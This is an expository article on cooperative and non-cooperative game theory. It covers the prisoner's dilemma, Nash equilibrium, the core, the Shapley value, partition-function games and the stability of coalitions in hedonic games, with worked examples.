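# Cooperative and competitive games: coalitions, contracts and hedonic games among many agents

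## What separates a cooperative game from a competitive one

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several decision-makers, each with its own aims, jointly determine what happens. Its models fall into two families, which differ in how agreements are enforced. In a cooperative game, groups of players can make binding agreements, meaning that something other than their own later choices, such as a court, holds them to what they agreed. In a non-cooperative game, which some texts call a competitive game, each player chooses alone and no agreement is binding unless the rules of the game enforce it. The mathematics of the two families looks quite different as a result.

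### The prisoner's dilemma and Nash equilibrium

The simplest way to describe a game is to list the players, each player's strategies, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. If everyone moves once, at the same time, a strategy is a single move. A payoff is a number for how much a player wants an outcome, all things considered, so it already includes any concern the player has for others.

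The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects separately and want each to testify against the other. Each can cooperate with the accomplice by staying silent, or defect by testifying. In the table, the first number in each cell is the first player's payoff, and higher is better.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
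| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first player gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives the first player exactly 1 more in both cases, so the first player doesn't need to guess what the second will do, and the second player can reason the same way. Both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 2 they would get if both cooperated. They end up worse off because each defection adds 1 to the defector's payoff and takes 2 from the other player's.

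A social dilemma is any game in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate. It can have many players. Suppose ten people have one coin each, and a common fund doubles every coin paid in and shares the result equally among the ten. Each person gets back only a fifth of the coin they pay in, so they always do better by keeping it. But if everyone keeps their coin, each ends up with one coin instead of the two they would have if everyone paid in.

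Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only its own. John Nash set out the idea in full in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) and proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. Some games have no equilibrium unless players randomise. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so whichever faces the players choose, one of them would do better to switch.

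The proof starts from any combination of randomised strategies. For each of a player's options, let g be the amount by which that option alone would beat the player's current mixture, or zero if it would not beat it. A rule then shifts the mixture towards the better options by replacing each option's probability c with (c + g)/(1 + G), where G is the sum of that player's g's. This rule is continuous, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule on a space of this kind leaves at least one point unchanged. Every mixture gives positive probability to at least one option that does no better than the mixture as a whole. That option has g = 0, so its probability would shrink if any of the player's other g's were positive. At a fixed point no probability shrinks, so every g must be zero. No player can then gain by switching, and the point is an equilibrium.

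### Binding and self-enforcing agreements

In the prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners would sign a contract to stay silent if a court would enforce it, which would remove the dilemma. Nash drew the boundary between the two kinds of game roughly at enforceable agreements. In his own theory, each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". In a cooperative game, as he described it, the players can talk and form coalitions, and an umpire enforces those coalitions.

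That wording combines communication and enforcement, and later theorists kept only enforcement. John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with Nash and Reinhard Selten, gave a clearer definition at a seminar marking the prize, published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). He defined cooperative games as those in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, so that they can fully commit themselves to particular strategies, and non-cooperative games as those in which they cannot. Because the definition includes threats, calling a game "cooperative" does not imply goodwill among the players.

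Letting the prisoners talk shows why enforcement is the right place for the line. They meet beforehand and each promises to stay silent. The promise changes none of the numbers in the table, so each still gains 1 by breaking it, and a prisoner who believes the other's promise gains 1 by breaking its own. Harrington (1987), in a dictionary entry also called *Non-cooperative Games*, puts the general point in terms of institutions: a game is cooperative if some institution can make any agreement binding, whatever behaviour an observer then sees. Without such an institution the only agreements that count are self-enforcing ones, which each party finds it best to keep so long as the others keep theirs. When players talk first and then move once, these are exactly the agreements to play a Nash equilibrium. Harrington's example is price-fixing. Most countries prohibit cartels, so firms that want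 to keep prices high have no court to appeal to and must find an arrangement that each of them would keep anyway. (Their customers presumably hope they fail. Cooperation among the players can be bad for everyone else.)

Van Damme (2014), in the encyclopedia entry *Non-Cooperative Games*, calls the terminology misleading, because players in both kinds of model pursue their own aims and the models differ only in what the rules allow players to do. The word "competitive" is worse, since it suggests a zero-sum game, in which the payoffs always add up to zero and whatever one player wins the others lose. The prisoner's dilemma is non-cooperative but not zero-sum, because the payoffs add up to 4, 3 or 2 depending on how many players defect. A zero-sum game can also be cooperative, as when two of the three players in a poker game have an enforceable pact to share their winnings. The Nobel Prize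 committee (2005) credited the economist Thomas Schelling with showing that non-cooperative games can describe the many ordinary social situations in which people have both common and conflicting interests and nothing enforces agreements.

Players in a competitive game may still cooperate. In the stag hunt, each of two players chooses between a safe action that always gives 3 and a risky one that gives 4 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the risky action is a Nash equilibrium without any contract, because a player who switches drops from 4 to 3. But the players need confidence in each other, since the risky action is worth taking only if the other player will take it with a probability above three quarters. Both choosing the safe action is also an equilibrium.

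Repetition can also make some agreements hold without a contract. Harrington takes a game with two self-enforcing agreements, one worth 2 to each player and the other worth 4. A third combination is worth 5 each but is not self-enforcing, because a player who breaks it gets 6. The same two players play this game a known number of times, T. They plan to play for 5 in every round except the last, and to finish with the agreement worth 4. If anyone cheats, they play the agreement worth 2 in every remaining round. The best time to cheat is the second-to-last round, where a player gains 1 and then loses 2 in the final round. Keeping to the plan earns 5T − 1 in total, compared with 5T − 2 for cheating, so the plan is self-enforcing. It depends on the game having both a good and a bad equilibrium to end on, which the prisoner's dilemma does not have.

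### What goes into each model and what comes out

A non-cooperative model specifies who can move, in what order and with what information, and what each outcome is worth to each player. It predicts what each player will do. The open question is often whether the players can reach an efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can be made better off without making another worse off.

A cooperative model starts from what each coalition can obtain and leaves out the players' moves. A coalition is any group of players that acts together, from a single player to all of them. Because agreements are binding, players can usually reach an efficient outcome. Harrington describes the remaining questions as which coalitions form and how their members divide the gains.

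A cooperative game is usually described by a characteristic function, v(S), which gives the total payoff a coalition S can secure. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player alone can guarantee 1 by defecting, and the pair can secure 4 by both cooperating. This reduces the payoff table to three numbers, 1, 1 and 4, which omit how a player might cheat because enforcement makes cheating irrelevant. With more players, the calculation gets harder because what a coalition can secure may depend on how outsiders respond.

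A single number per coalition is enough only if utility is transferable, meaning that the members can divide their gain in any way, as they could divide money. The two prisoners could then share their 4 however they like, and the first player could get as much as 3 while leaving the second the 1 that it could have had alone. If the payoffs are instead years of freedom, which nobody can hand over, the pair can still choose among the cells of the table or toss a coin between them. If the second player is to expect at least 1, the best the first can do is an even chance between (2, 2) and (3, 0), which is worth 2.5 to it on average. With non-transferable utility like this, the model has to list the combinations of payoffs that each coalition can reach. In *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, Ray treats non-transferable utility as the general case and the single number as a special one. Nash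 had already objected that assuming transferable payoffs was unnecessarily restrictive, because any transfers the players can make can be included in the game as moves.

A partition, or coalition structure, divides the players into coalitions so that each player is in exactly one. Three players have five partitions: all together, all apart, and three ways of pairing two players and leaving the third alone. Ten players have 115,975. Much of cooperative theory assumes that all the players form a single coalition and studies how they divide the gains. One approach is to find the core, the set of outcomes where no coalition could make all its members better off by breaking away.

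In a hedonic game, each agent ranks the groups it could belong to and cares about nothing else, as might roughly be true of people choosing housemates. This is an extreme case of non-transferable utility, because a group has nothing to divide once it has formed. The outcome is just a partition of the agents into groups. Hedonic games do not fit neatly into either the cooperative or the competitive family. One can ask whether a single agent would want to move to another group, as in Nash equilibrium, or whether several agents would leave together to form a new group, which assumes they can rely on each other to follow through.

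### From von Neumann and Morgenstern to Nash

The mathematician John von Neumann published a theory of two-person zero-sum games in 1928. In 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, half of which deals with coalitions, side payments (transfers from one player to another) and binding agreements. According to Van Damme, they thought that choosing an ally becomes crucial once a game has three players and that side payments hold an alliance together, so they assumed that something would enforce both the alliances and the payments. This approach left the results vague, and Harsanyi (1966) complained in *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations* that their theory did not pick out a definite set of payoffs outside the two-person zero-sum case.

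Nash arrived at Princeton in September 1948, aged twenty, and had his equilibrium theorem ready for publication fourteen months later. His May 1950 thesis was 27 double-spaced pages long. The prisoner's dilemma dates from the same spring. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Nash's adviser, Albert Tucker, was on leave at Stanford, where a shortage of offices had put him among the psychologists. One of them asked him to give a seminar on his work, and Tucker invented the dilemma for it.

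Nash considered non-cooperative models more basic. He proposed analysing a cooperative game by writing its negotiations as moves in a larger non-cooperative game, an approach now known as the Nash program. According to Harsanyi, however, theorists treated the two families as separate disciplines and worked mostly on cooperative games until the 1970s, when interest shifted towards non-cooperative models, including models of bargaining. Van Damme agrees with Nash that a cooperative game can always be analysed this way but doubts that it is always wise, because a model that includes every offer and reply can become too complicated to be useful.

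### What a theorem, a simulation and an experiment can establish

Nash's theorem proves that every finite game has an equilibrium, but it doesn't show which one the players will reach if there are several, or whether they will reach any. Computational results are also theorems, about how many steps a procedure needs. They matter because a stable grouping may exist but take too long to find.

Experiments show what particular players did with particular payoffs. An early example in Nash's 1951 paper is a game with two equilibria without randomising, one giving the players 1 and 2 and the other giving them 2 and 1, plus a third with randomising. All three meet the definition of equilibrium equally well, but Nash remarked that empirical tests showed a tendency towards the first. A likely reason is that the strategies leading to the first risk a loss of only 1 if the players fail to coordinate,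 while those leading to the second risk a loss of 4. Experimental results may not apply to other players and stakes. Histories of real markets help show whether results about people apply more widely, but they offer less control over what caused what. Experiments with language models are also harder to interpret because the models have very probably read about the prisoner's dilemma beforehand.

Simulations show where a given learning rule leads in a given game. In his thesis, Nash sketched an interpretation of equilibrium that suits simulations, in which large populations of players need not understand the game and find out over time which strategies work best. If their behaviour settles down, it settles at an equilibrium, but that depends on how they learn. In the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, the economist Jörgen Weibull pointed out that players who only copy strategies already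 in use can stay away from equilibrium indefinitely. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperators who imitate each other would cooperate forever, because nobody would ever try defection.

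## Theorems on what a coalition can win and how to divide it

When agreements are binding and utility is transferable, the characteristic function v describes the whole game by assigning a number v(S) to each coalition S, with zero for the empty coalition. Three players can form seven nonempty coalitions, so their game takes seven numbers to describe, while a ten-player game takes 1,023. The grand coalition N contains all the players, and the main problem is how to divide v(N).

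### Divisions that no coalition can improve on

A division x lists a payoff for each player, and x(S) is the total that the members of S receive. The division is in the core if the players share out exactly what they have, x(N) = v(N), and no coalition S receives less than it could secure alone, x(S) ≥ v(S). If x(S) < v(S) for some coalition S, its members can leave, secure v(S) by themselves and split it so that each gets more. The economist Francis Edgeworth wrote about such "final settlements" in 1881, and *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) credits Donald Gillies with bringing the idea into game theory in the 1950s.

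In the three-player majority game, any two of the players A, B and C can win a total of 1 to divide between them. All three together can also win 1, and a player alone can win nothing. *Games in Coalitional Form* (Kalai, 2007) gives the example of a parliament where a law needs 50 votes and three parties have 12, 38 and 49. Any two parties have enough votes and no party has enough alone, so all three are in the same position despite their different sizes.

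A division in the core would have to satisfy three inequalities:

x(A) + x(B) ≥ 1, x(A) + x(C) ≥ 1, x(B) + x(C) ≥ 1.

Each payoff appears twice, so adding the three inequalities gives 2(x(A) + x(B) + x(C)) ≥ 3. The players would need a total of at least 1.5 but have only 1, so the core is empty. If A and B agree on half each, C can offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4. B, who now has nothing, can then offer C half, and the bidding can continue indefinitely. Enforcement holds players to a deal after they sign it, but for every possible deal here, two players would both prefer a different one.

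The glove game has a core. Player L owns a left glove, and players R1 and R2 own a right glove each. A pair sells for 1 and an unpaired glove is worthless, so a coalition is worth 1 if it contains L and at least one of the others, and 0 otherwise. L and R1 can sell a pair without R2, so in any core division they must get at least 1 between them, which leaves nothing for R2. The same argument applied to L and R2 leaves nothing for R1, so the only division in the core gives L everything. If R1 asked for 0.1, for example, R2 could replace R1 in the sale by asking for 0.05.

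### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing the gains according to what each player adds. The players are assumed to arrive one at a time, with every order equally likely. Each player receives its Shapley value, which is the average amount, over all the orders, that its arrival adds to the worth of the group already there. The three players in the glove game can arrive in six orders, with the following results.

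| Order of arrival | L adds | R1 adds | R2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, R1, R2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L, R2, R1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R1, L, R2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R2, L, R1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R1, R2, L | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R2, R1, L | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

For n players, the value of player i is

φ(i) = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that contains i, and s is the number of players in S. The fraction is the probability that i arrives to find exactly the other members of S already there.

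Shapley derived this formula from four axioms, or requirements that a fair rule should meet, and proved that no other rule satisfies all four. The payoffs must add up to v(N). Two players who contribute the same amount to every coalition must get the same payoff. A player who contributes nothing to any coalition must get nothing. If the players play two games at once, each player's payoff in the combined game must be the sum of its payoffs in the separate games.

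The proof breaks a game into team games, in which a certain team produces 1 if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. Players outside the team contribute nothing, so they get nothing, and the members are interchangeable, so they share the 1 equally. Every game is a sum of multiples of team games in exactly one way, so the adding-up axiom determines every payoff. The glove game is the team game for L and R1, plus the one for L and R2, minus the one for all three. L therefore gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and R1 and R2 each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, as in the table.

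The axiom about combined games is the hardest of the four to justify as a matter of fairness, and Serrano regards it as a mathematical convenience. But the Shapley value can be derived without it. Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* drops both that axiom and the one about players who contribute nothing. It instead requires that a player's payoff depend only on what the player adds to coalitions, and never fall when those additions rise. Together with equal treatment and full division of v(N), this requirement gives the same formula.

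In the glove game, no division of the 1 is both fair in this sense and stable. At the Shapley value, L and R1 get 5/6 between them, but they could drop R2 and share 1. The only stable division gives R1 and R2 nothing, although either of their gloves would complete a pair if the other were missing. Serrano accordingly presents the core as a prediction of what happens when coalitions form freely, and the Shapley value as a recommendation about who deserves what.

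That division of labour does not always hold. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, pointed out that owners of the glove in oversupply could collude to support its price. If R1 and R2 first sign a binding contract to sell as one, L faces a single seller whose position is as strong as its own. An even split would give R1 and R2 a quarter each, which is more than they get from either the core or the Shapley value. The core excludes this split because L could do better by tempting one of them away, but their contract would prevent that. So the Shapley value may sometimes better predict what hard bargainers would do.

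The core is also very sensitive to small changes in a market. With two left gloves and two right gloves, a right glove can have any price from 0 to 1 in the core, so long as every pair sells on the same terms. Adding a third right glove forces the price of right gloves to zero. In Shapley's calculations, the Shapley value of owning a right glove falls only from 0.5 to 0.233 with that addition, and it is still 0.341 with seven left and eight right gloves. The gap between the Shapley value and the core price closes in large markets if the surplus of right gloves grows in proportion to the market.

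Every game has a Shapley value, so the value can also measure the players' power when no division is stable. Serrano considers a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a law, with one party of 35 seats and five of 13. The core is empty. The large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only if it arrives third or fourth out of six, so its value is 1/3, and the small parties get 2/15 each. These values are close to the parties' shares of the seats, but they need not be. If two parties have 48 seats each and four have one seat each, the large parties get 0.3 each and the tiny ones 0.1 each, because each large party needs the tiny ones to outvote the other.

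### When a stable division exists

Adding up three inequalities was enough to show that the majority game has no stable division. Olga Bondareva in 1963, and independently Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, proved that a calculation of this kind always settles the matter. Give each coalition S a weight w(S) of zero or more, so that for every player the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. Kalai interprets these as part-time coalitions, where each player has one unit of time and w(S) is the share of it that the members of S spend working together. The core is non-empty if and only if

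Σ w(S) v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every such set of weights. In words, no part-time arrangement produces more than everyone working together full time.

Every game with a core passes this test. If x is in the core, every v(S) is at most x(S), so Σ w(S) v(S) is at most Σ w(S) x(S). The weights of the coalitions containing any given player add up to 1, so the second sum equals x(N), which is v(N). The converse follows from the duality theorem of linear programming. The majority game fails the test because letting each pair work half the time produces 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, which is more than 1. The glove game passes because every productive coalition needs L, who has only one unit of time, so no arrangement can produce more than 1.

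*On the Set of Balanced Games* explains that it is enough to check a finite list of weightings. With three players, the list consists of the partitions and the arrangement in which each pair works half the time. So if no partition produces more than v(N), the core is non-empty exactly when the worths of the three pairs add up to at most 2v(N).

Convex games always pass. A game is convex if v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all coalitions S and T, where S ∪ T contains everyone in either coalition and S ∩ T everyone in both. This is the same as requiring that a player never adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, showed how closely the core and the value fit together in these games. Line the players up in any order and pay each one what it adds on arrival. When a member of S arrives, all the members of S ahead of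 it in the line are already there, perhaps along with others, so it adds at least as much as it would have added if only S had been arriving. The members of S therefore receive at least v(S) in total, which means that every order produces a division in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions, so it is in the core too, and the conflict between fairness and stability disappears. (The glove game is not convex. R2 adds 1 to L alone but nothing to L and R1 together.)

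In Kalai's example of cost sharing, three towns, E, W and S, need water purification plants, which would cost 20, 30 and 50 million dollars if built separately. A joint plant would cost 40 for E and W, 60 for E and S, 80 for W and S, and also 80 for all three. The savings from cooperation are therefore 10, 10, 0 and 20, and this game is convex. The Shapley value gives E a saving of 10 and the others 5 each, so the towns pay 10, 25 and 45. No pair would want to leave. For instance, E and W together pay 35, but their own joint plant would cost 40. Splitting the 80 equally would fail because E would pay almost 27 for a plant it could build alone for 20.

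Many games that are not convex still have a core. According to Kalai, Herbert Scarf proved in 1967 that games in which players trade goods they own have one, and Shapley and Martin Shubik proved a converse, that if a game and the smaller game within each of its coalitions all have cores, then some market of this kind has the same characteristic function. Serrano adds that when everyone in a market takes prices as given, the competitive outcome is always in the core. As more copies of each trader join the market, the other outcomes leave the core, which helps explain why stable bargains in large markets look like market prices.

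The nucleolus selects exactly one division in every game, even when the core is empty or contains many divisions. For a division x, the complaint of coalition S is v(S) − x(S). The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. It lies in the core whenever the core is nonempty. In the majority game, it gives each player a third.

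### Where v(S) comes from

So far the numbers v(S) have been given. Deriving them from a strategic game requires an assumption about what the players outside S will do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the outsiders act together to make the total payoff to S as low as possible, so v(S) is the highest total that the members of S can guarantee themselves by choosing a joint strategy.

In a zero-sum game this is reasonable, because outsiders gain whatever the coalition loses. It also does no harm in the common-fund game described earlier, in which ten people decide whether to pay in a coin, because the worst outsiders can do to a coalition is keep their coins, and they would do that anyway. But in many games outsiders can hurt the coalition only by hurting themselves. Shapley warned that v(S) is then "too pessimistic", and recommended Harsanyi's modified function, which accounts for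 how much threats hurt the people who make them.

A market with three firms shows how much the assumption can matter. The firms produce at no cost, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity they sell. Merged firms act as one seller. If k sellers choose their quantities independently, each earns (12/(k + 1))² in the Nash equilibrium.

| Which firms have merged | Separate sellers | Profit of each seller |
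|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 |
| Two | 2 | 16 |
| All three | 1 | 36 |

Outsiders could flood the market with 12 units and drive the price to zero, so under the worst-case assumption any coalition of fewer than all three firms is worth nothing. The core then contains every division of the 36, including those that leave one firm with nothing. Yet that firm would earn something if it left, because the others would destroy their own profits by flooding the market. The worst-case assumption therefore understates what a firm can gain by leaving, and makes too many divisions look stable.

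Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, replaced the characteristic function with one that accounts for how the outsiders group themselves. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S; P), depends on the whole partition P to which S belongs. In one example, a firm on its own is worth 9 if the other two firms are separate and 16 if they have merged. Chander (2015), in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, gives climate treaties as another case, because what the signatories get depends on what countries outside the treaty do.

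A coalition that considers leaving has to predict how the rest will regroup, and the core depends on that prediction. It is called the gamma-core if everyone left behind is assumed to split up, and the delta-core if they are assumed to stay together. If one of the three firms leaves and the others split up, it earns 9. A pair that leaves earns 16. Dividing the 36 equally gives each firm 12 and each pair 24, so nobody leaves. But if the two remaining firms stay together, a firm that leaves earns 16. Each of the three would then demand at least 16, and no division is stable because those demands total 48, more than the 36 available. Splitting up is more plausible in this market, because the two remaining firms earn 18 between them if they split up and only 16 if they stay merged. A climate treaty may well be different, because if the remaining countries would still want to cut emissions together,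 a country that leaves can benefit from their cuts without making its own.

The model in this example is a hybrid in which merged firms have a binding agreement and separate sellers play a Nash equilibrium against each other. *Coalition Formation* (Ray and Vohra, 2015) surveys the large literature built on that combination. The Shapley value also had to be rethought, because what a player adds to a coalition now depends on how the other players are grouped. *Values of games in partition function form* (Myerson, 1977) adapts Shapley's axioms to this setting, and Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017) review later extensions. By 1977 theorists had proposed several dozen alternatives to von Neumann and Morgenstern's formulation, and Lucas and Maceli judged in *Discrete Partition Function Games* (1977) that none of them suited every application.

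### One coalition or several

Dividing v(N) makes sense only if everyone joins the grand coalition. The usual reason for assuming they do is superadditivity, which means that v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T are disjoint. Two groups that merge can still act as they did separately, so merging should not reduce their total value. If the game is superadditive, no partition of the agents produces more than v(N), so the only remaining question is how to divide it.

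Aumann and Drèze (1974), in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, explain why it can fail. Acting together may be costly or illegal. It may also change how people behave. For example, two farmers who pool their land and share the proceeds may both work less hard. They therefore fix a partition in advance and require each group B in it to divide exactly its own worth, x(B) = v(B), with no side payments between groups.

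They found that with the partition fixed, Shapley's axioms give each player the Shapley value they would have if nobody outside their group existed, whereas the core and the nucleolus still depend on what players could get by leaving. In one of their examples, a player W has two votes, players X, Y and Z have one each, and any coalition with three votes wins 1. Let W, X and Y form a group and leave Z alone. Within the group, W needs either X or Y to win, and they can't win without W, so this is the glove game again, and the Shapley value gives W 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. But X and Y could also win with Z, so the nucleolus gives W 1/2 and X and Y 1/4 each. Without Z, it would give W everything. The core is empty. W could win with Z, who is getting nothing, so W must get the whole 1, but then X, Y and Z could do better together.

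A partition can be stable in the sense of the core only if no other partition has a larger total value. If another one did, its groups would together be worth more than the players now receive, so at least one group would be worth more than its own members receive, and they would leave to form it. Finding a stable outcome therefore requires finding a partition with the largest total value, which can be computationally hard when there are many players.

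Players may also split into groups even when they would produce more together. Aumann and Drèze mention academics who could earn more abroad but prefer to live in their own country. Such preferences are hard to measure or prove to colleagues. The academics may also agree to keep these preferences out of salary negotiations, because otherwise those most attached to their country would have the weakest threat to leave and be paid less.

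Another of their explanations, which they credit to Michael Maschler, needs no such preferences. Suppose each of three players gets nothing alone, any pair gets 8, and all three together get 9. If two of them happen to meet for lunch without the third, they will probably sign a deal at once and take 4 each. Inviting the third player would add 1 to the total, but an equal split would then give them only 3 each, and the outcome of a three-way negotiation would be uncertain. The deal has to be binding before the third player hears of it, because the third could offer either of them 5 to switch and still keep 3.

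## Theorems on hedonic games: which groups hold together

Suppose every group in the lunch game must split its earnings equally. Each player then gets 4 in a pair, 3 with all three together and nothing alone. The player left out of a pair can no longer offer either member more than 4, so the pair lasts. The game is now a hedonic game, because with the shares fixed, the players only choose which group to be in, and each can rank the possible groups in advance.

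### From dividing gains to choosing company

A hedonic game consists of a finite set N of agents and, for each agent i, a ranking, possibly with ties, of all the coalitions that contain i. An outcome is a partition π of N into coalitions, and π(i) is the coalition that contains i. Agent i compares two partitions only by comparing its own coalitions in them, so if agent 1 is alone, it doesn't care whether agents 2 and 3 are together or apart.

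Any game with transferable utility becomes hedonic once a rule fixes how each coalition S divides v(S). Under equal sharing, each member of S gets v(S)/|S|, where |S| is the number of members, and ranks coalitions by that amount. Other rules can lead to different groups. Suppose the owners in the glove game use the Shapley value inside whatever coalition they form. L gets 2/3 in a coalition with both R1 and R2, but only 1/2 with R1 alone. When shares were negotiable, L and R1 could gain by dropping R2. Under the Shapley rule, L would lose by dropping R2, because L's larger share depends on having two possible partners, so all three stay together.

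L's share falls when R2 leaves, even though fewer people are sharing the same total of 1. *A note on the paradox of smaller coalitions* (Dimitrov and Haake, 2006) studies this effect in games where every coalition either wins or loses. If the division rule never produces the paradox, some partition is in the core. The glove game has a core partition despite the paradox, so avoiding the paradox is sufficient but not necessary for a core partition to exist.

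The word "hedonic" comes from *Hedonic Coalitions* (Greenberg and Drèze, 1980), which models a person's utility as depending on both what they consume and which coalition they belong to. Greenberg and Drèze were surprised to find that an efficient outcome may require transfers between coalitions. *Core in a simple coalition formation game* (Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi, 2001) and *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) removed consumption and kept only people's preferences over which coalition they belong to. Karakaya and Klaus credit these two papers with the formal model that theorists now use.

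### Who can leave, and who has to agree

Theorists use several tests of stability, which differ in who may move and whose consent they need.

| Test | What would upset the partition |
|---|---|
| Core | A group of any size whose members would all be better off as a coalition of their own |
| Nash stability | One agent who would prefer to join another existing coalition or to be alone |
| Individual stability | One such agent, if the move makes nobody in the coalition it joins worse off |
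| Contractual individual stability | One such agent, if the move makes nobody worse off in either the coalition it joins or the one it leaves |

Every Nash-stable partition is individually stable, and every individually stable partition is contractually individually stable, because each added requirement can only rule out moves.

Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski (2022), in *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures*, compare individual stability to the admission rules of the European Union and NATO, whose treaties require every current member to approve a new one. Members can leave either organization without the others' permission. Contractual individual stability is more like a partnership that nobody can leave without the other partners' consent.

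Only this last test guarantees a stable partition in every hedonic game. Each permitted move makes the mover better off and nobody worse off, so the agents can never return to an earlier partition, and because there are finitely many partitions, the moves must stop. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Zech and Bullinger, 2025) also considers voting rules, such as requiring a majority of the members who care either way to approve a move. None of the voting rules it lists provides the same guarantee unless it requires unanimity in both the group the agent leaves and the group it joins.

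The core allows joint moves, but everyone who takes part must gain. Suppose agent 1 wants company and agent 2 is indifferent. If both are alone, the partition is in the core, because agent 2 would gain nothing from a pair. It is not individually stable, because agent 1 could join agent 2 without making agent 2 worse off. If no agent is ever indifferent between two coalitions, every core partition is individually stable. Members who accept a newcomer must then all gain, so they and the newcomer would form a group that rules the original partition out of the core. A stricter version of the core lets a group leave if at least one member gains and none loses. Aziz and Brandl (2012), in *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, prove that any partition that passes this stricter test is also individually stable, even when some agents are indifferent.

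### Three small games

In the game of the undesired guest, agents 1 and 2 most want to be together without agent 3, and each would rather be alone than in any group with agent 3. Agent 3 most wants to be with both of them and least wants to be alone. The partition {1, 2}, {3} is in the core, because agents 1 and 2 already have their favourite coalition and agent 3 cannot form a new one without them. It is also individually stable, because they would refuse to let agent 3 in. It is not Nash-stable, because Nash stability lets agent 3 join them without their consent. No other partition is Nash-stable either. Whoever is with agent 3 wants to leave, and if all three are alone, agents 1 and 2 want to join each other.

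The second game is called "two is a company, three is a crowd". In the version that *Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) uses as its running example, each of three agents prefers a pair to being alone, and being alone to a group of three. Agent 1 likes agent 2 best, agent 2 likes agent 3 best, and agent 3 likes agent 1 best. If agents 1 and 2 are together, agent 2 will leave for agent 3, who would rather be in a pair than alone. Agent 3 will then leave for agent 1, and agent 1 for agent 2, which restores the original pair. The core is empty and no partition is individually stable. Every partition into a pair and a single agent is contractually individually stable, but only because the agent who would lose a partner can veto the departure.

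A small change to the lunch game can produce this cycle. Suppose pairs split their 8 into 4.5 and 3.5 instead of equally. Player 1 takes the larger share with player 2, player 2 takes it with player 3, and player 3 takes it with player 1. Whichever pair forms, the player with the smaller share does better by leaving to join the third player. The core is therefore empty, although any pair was stable with equal shares. Unlike in Aziz and Savani's version, all three together still get 3 each, which is better than being alone. The group of three is Nash-stable, because a player who leaves alone has nobody to join and gets nothing. Two players who leave together both gain, so a Nash-stable partition need not be in the core.

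The smallest game without a Nash-stable partition has two agents. Bullinger and Kraiczy (2024), in *Stability in Random Hedonic Games*, call it run-and-chase. Alice wants to be alone and Bob wants to be with Alice, so he joins her when they are apart and she leaves when they are together. The game has the same structure as matching pennies. If Bob needs Alice's consent to join, the partition with both apart is individually stable. It is also in the core. Under contractual individual stability, the partition with both together is stable too, because Alice needs Bob's consent to leave and he won't give it. Every hedonic game has a partition that is stable in this last sense, but it may contain a group that a member would leave if free to do so.

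Such examples might be rare. Bullinger and Kraiczy tested this by drawing how much each agent likes each other agent uniformly at random between −1 and 1. An agent's value for a group is the sum of how much it likes the other members. As the number of agents grows, the probability that a Nash-stable partition exists tends to zero. But with probability tending to one, their algorithm finds a partition where each agent is at least as well off as it would be alone and some member of every other group would object to its joining, so the partition is individually stable. The size of the groups grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents. Each member has an even chance of disliking a given newcomer, so a randomly chosen group of 20 would unanimously welcome one only about once in a million times. Most real preferences are less random than this. If agents like each other on average,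 everyone will want to stay in one large group, so that group is Nash-stable.

### Describing preferences compactly

With n agents, each agent has 2^(n−1) coalitions to rank, which is 512 for ten agents and more than half a million for twenty. Nobody could write down such a ranking for a large game, so most theorems concern preferences that can be described more briefly.

In an additively separable game, agent i assigns a value v_i(j) to every other agent j, and its utility from a coalition is the sum of its values for the other members, so 380 values are enough to describe a game with 20 agents. In a fractional game, the agent's utility is that sum divided by the size of the coalition, including the agent. Suppose an agent values a friend at 3 and an acquaintance at 1. In an additively separable game it wants both of them, since 4 is more than 3. In a fractional game it wants only the friend,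 since 3/2 is more than 4/3. Brandl, Brandt and Strobel (2015), in *Fractional Hedonic Games*, suggest political parties as an application. A larger party has more influence, but its members agree with each other less on average, which makes it more likely to split.

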